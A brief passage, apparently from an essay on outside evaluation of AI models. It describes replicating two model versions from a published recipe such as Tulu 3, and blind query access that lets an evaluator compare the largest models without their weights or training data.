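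Outsiders can train both versions themselves when a developer has published its data and methods, as with the Tulu 3 recipe for Llama-3.1-8B. But small models may not behave like the largest commercial ones. To test the largest models, a developer could let an outside evaluator send the same questions to both versions and read the answers. The evaluator would not need the weights or the training data, and could score the answers without knowing which version each came from.
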